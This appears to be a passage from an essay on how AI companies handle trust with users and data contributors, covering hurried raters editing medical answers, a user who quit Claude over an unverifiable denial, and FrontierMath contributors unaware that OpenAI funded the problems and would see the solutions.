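For users, the stakes are highest when they cannot judge an answer themselves. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a rater who edited answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer under time pressure. She imagined someone sitting in a car just after the diagnosis, reading the answer she was editing. That person might reasonably want to know whether hurried judgments by non-specialists helped decide which model answers medical questions.

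Vague assurances can also make users lose trust in a company. Mestre decided to stop using Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. He could not check the denial, and a more precise one might not have changed his mind. But researchers with unpublished results need to know which kinds of account a promise covers before they share their work.

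A company may also use an outside evaluator's test to build the product the evaluator meant to measure. The mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath signed confidentiality agreements and avoided emailing about their work so that the problems would not leak. Many did not know that an AI company was paying for the problems or would see the solutions. In the discussion of Besiroglu's reply, one commenter suggested that some contributors had probably thought they were helping to warn of dangerous capabilities, not setting a target for OpenAI.

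Others urged Epoch to get OpenAI's promise in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, so they can at least refuse.
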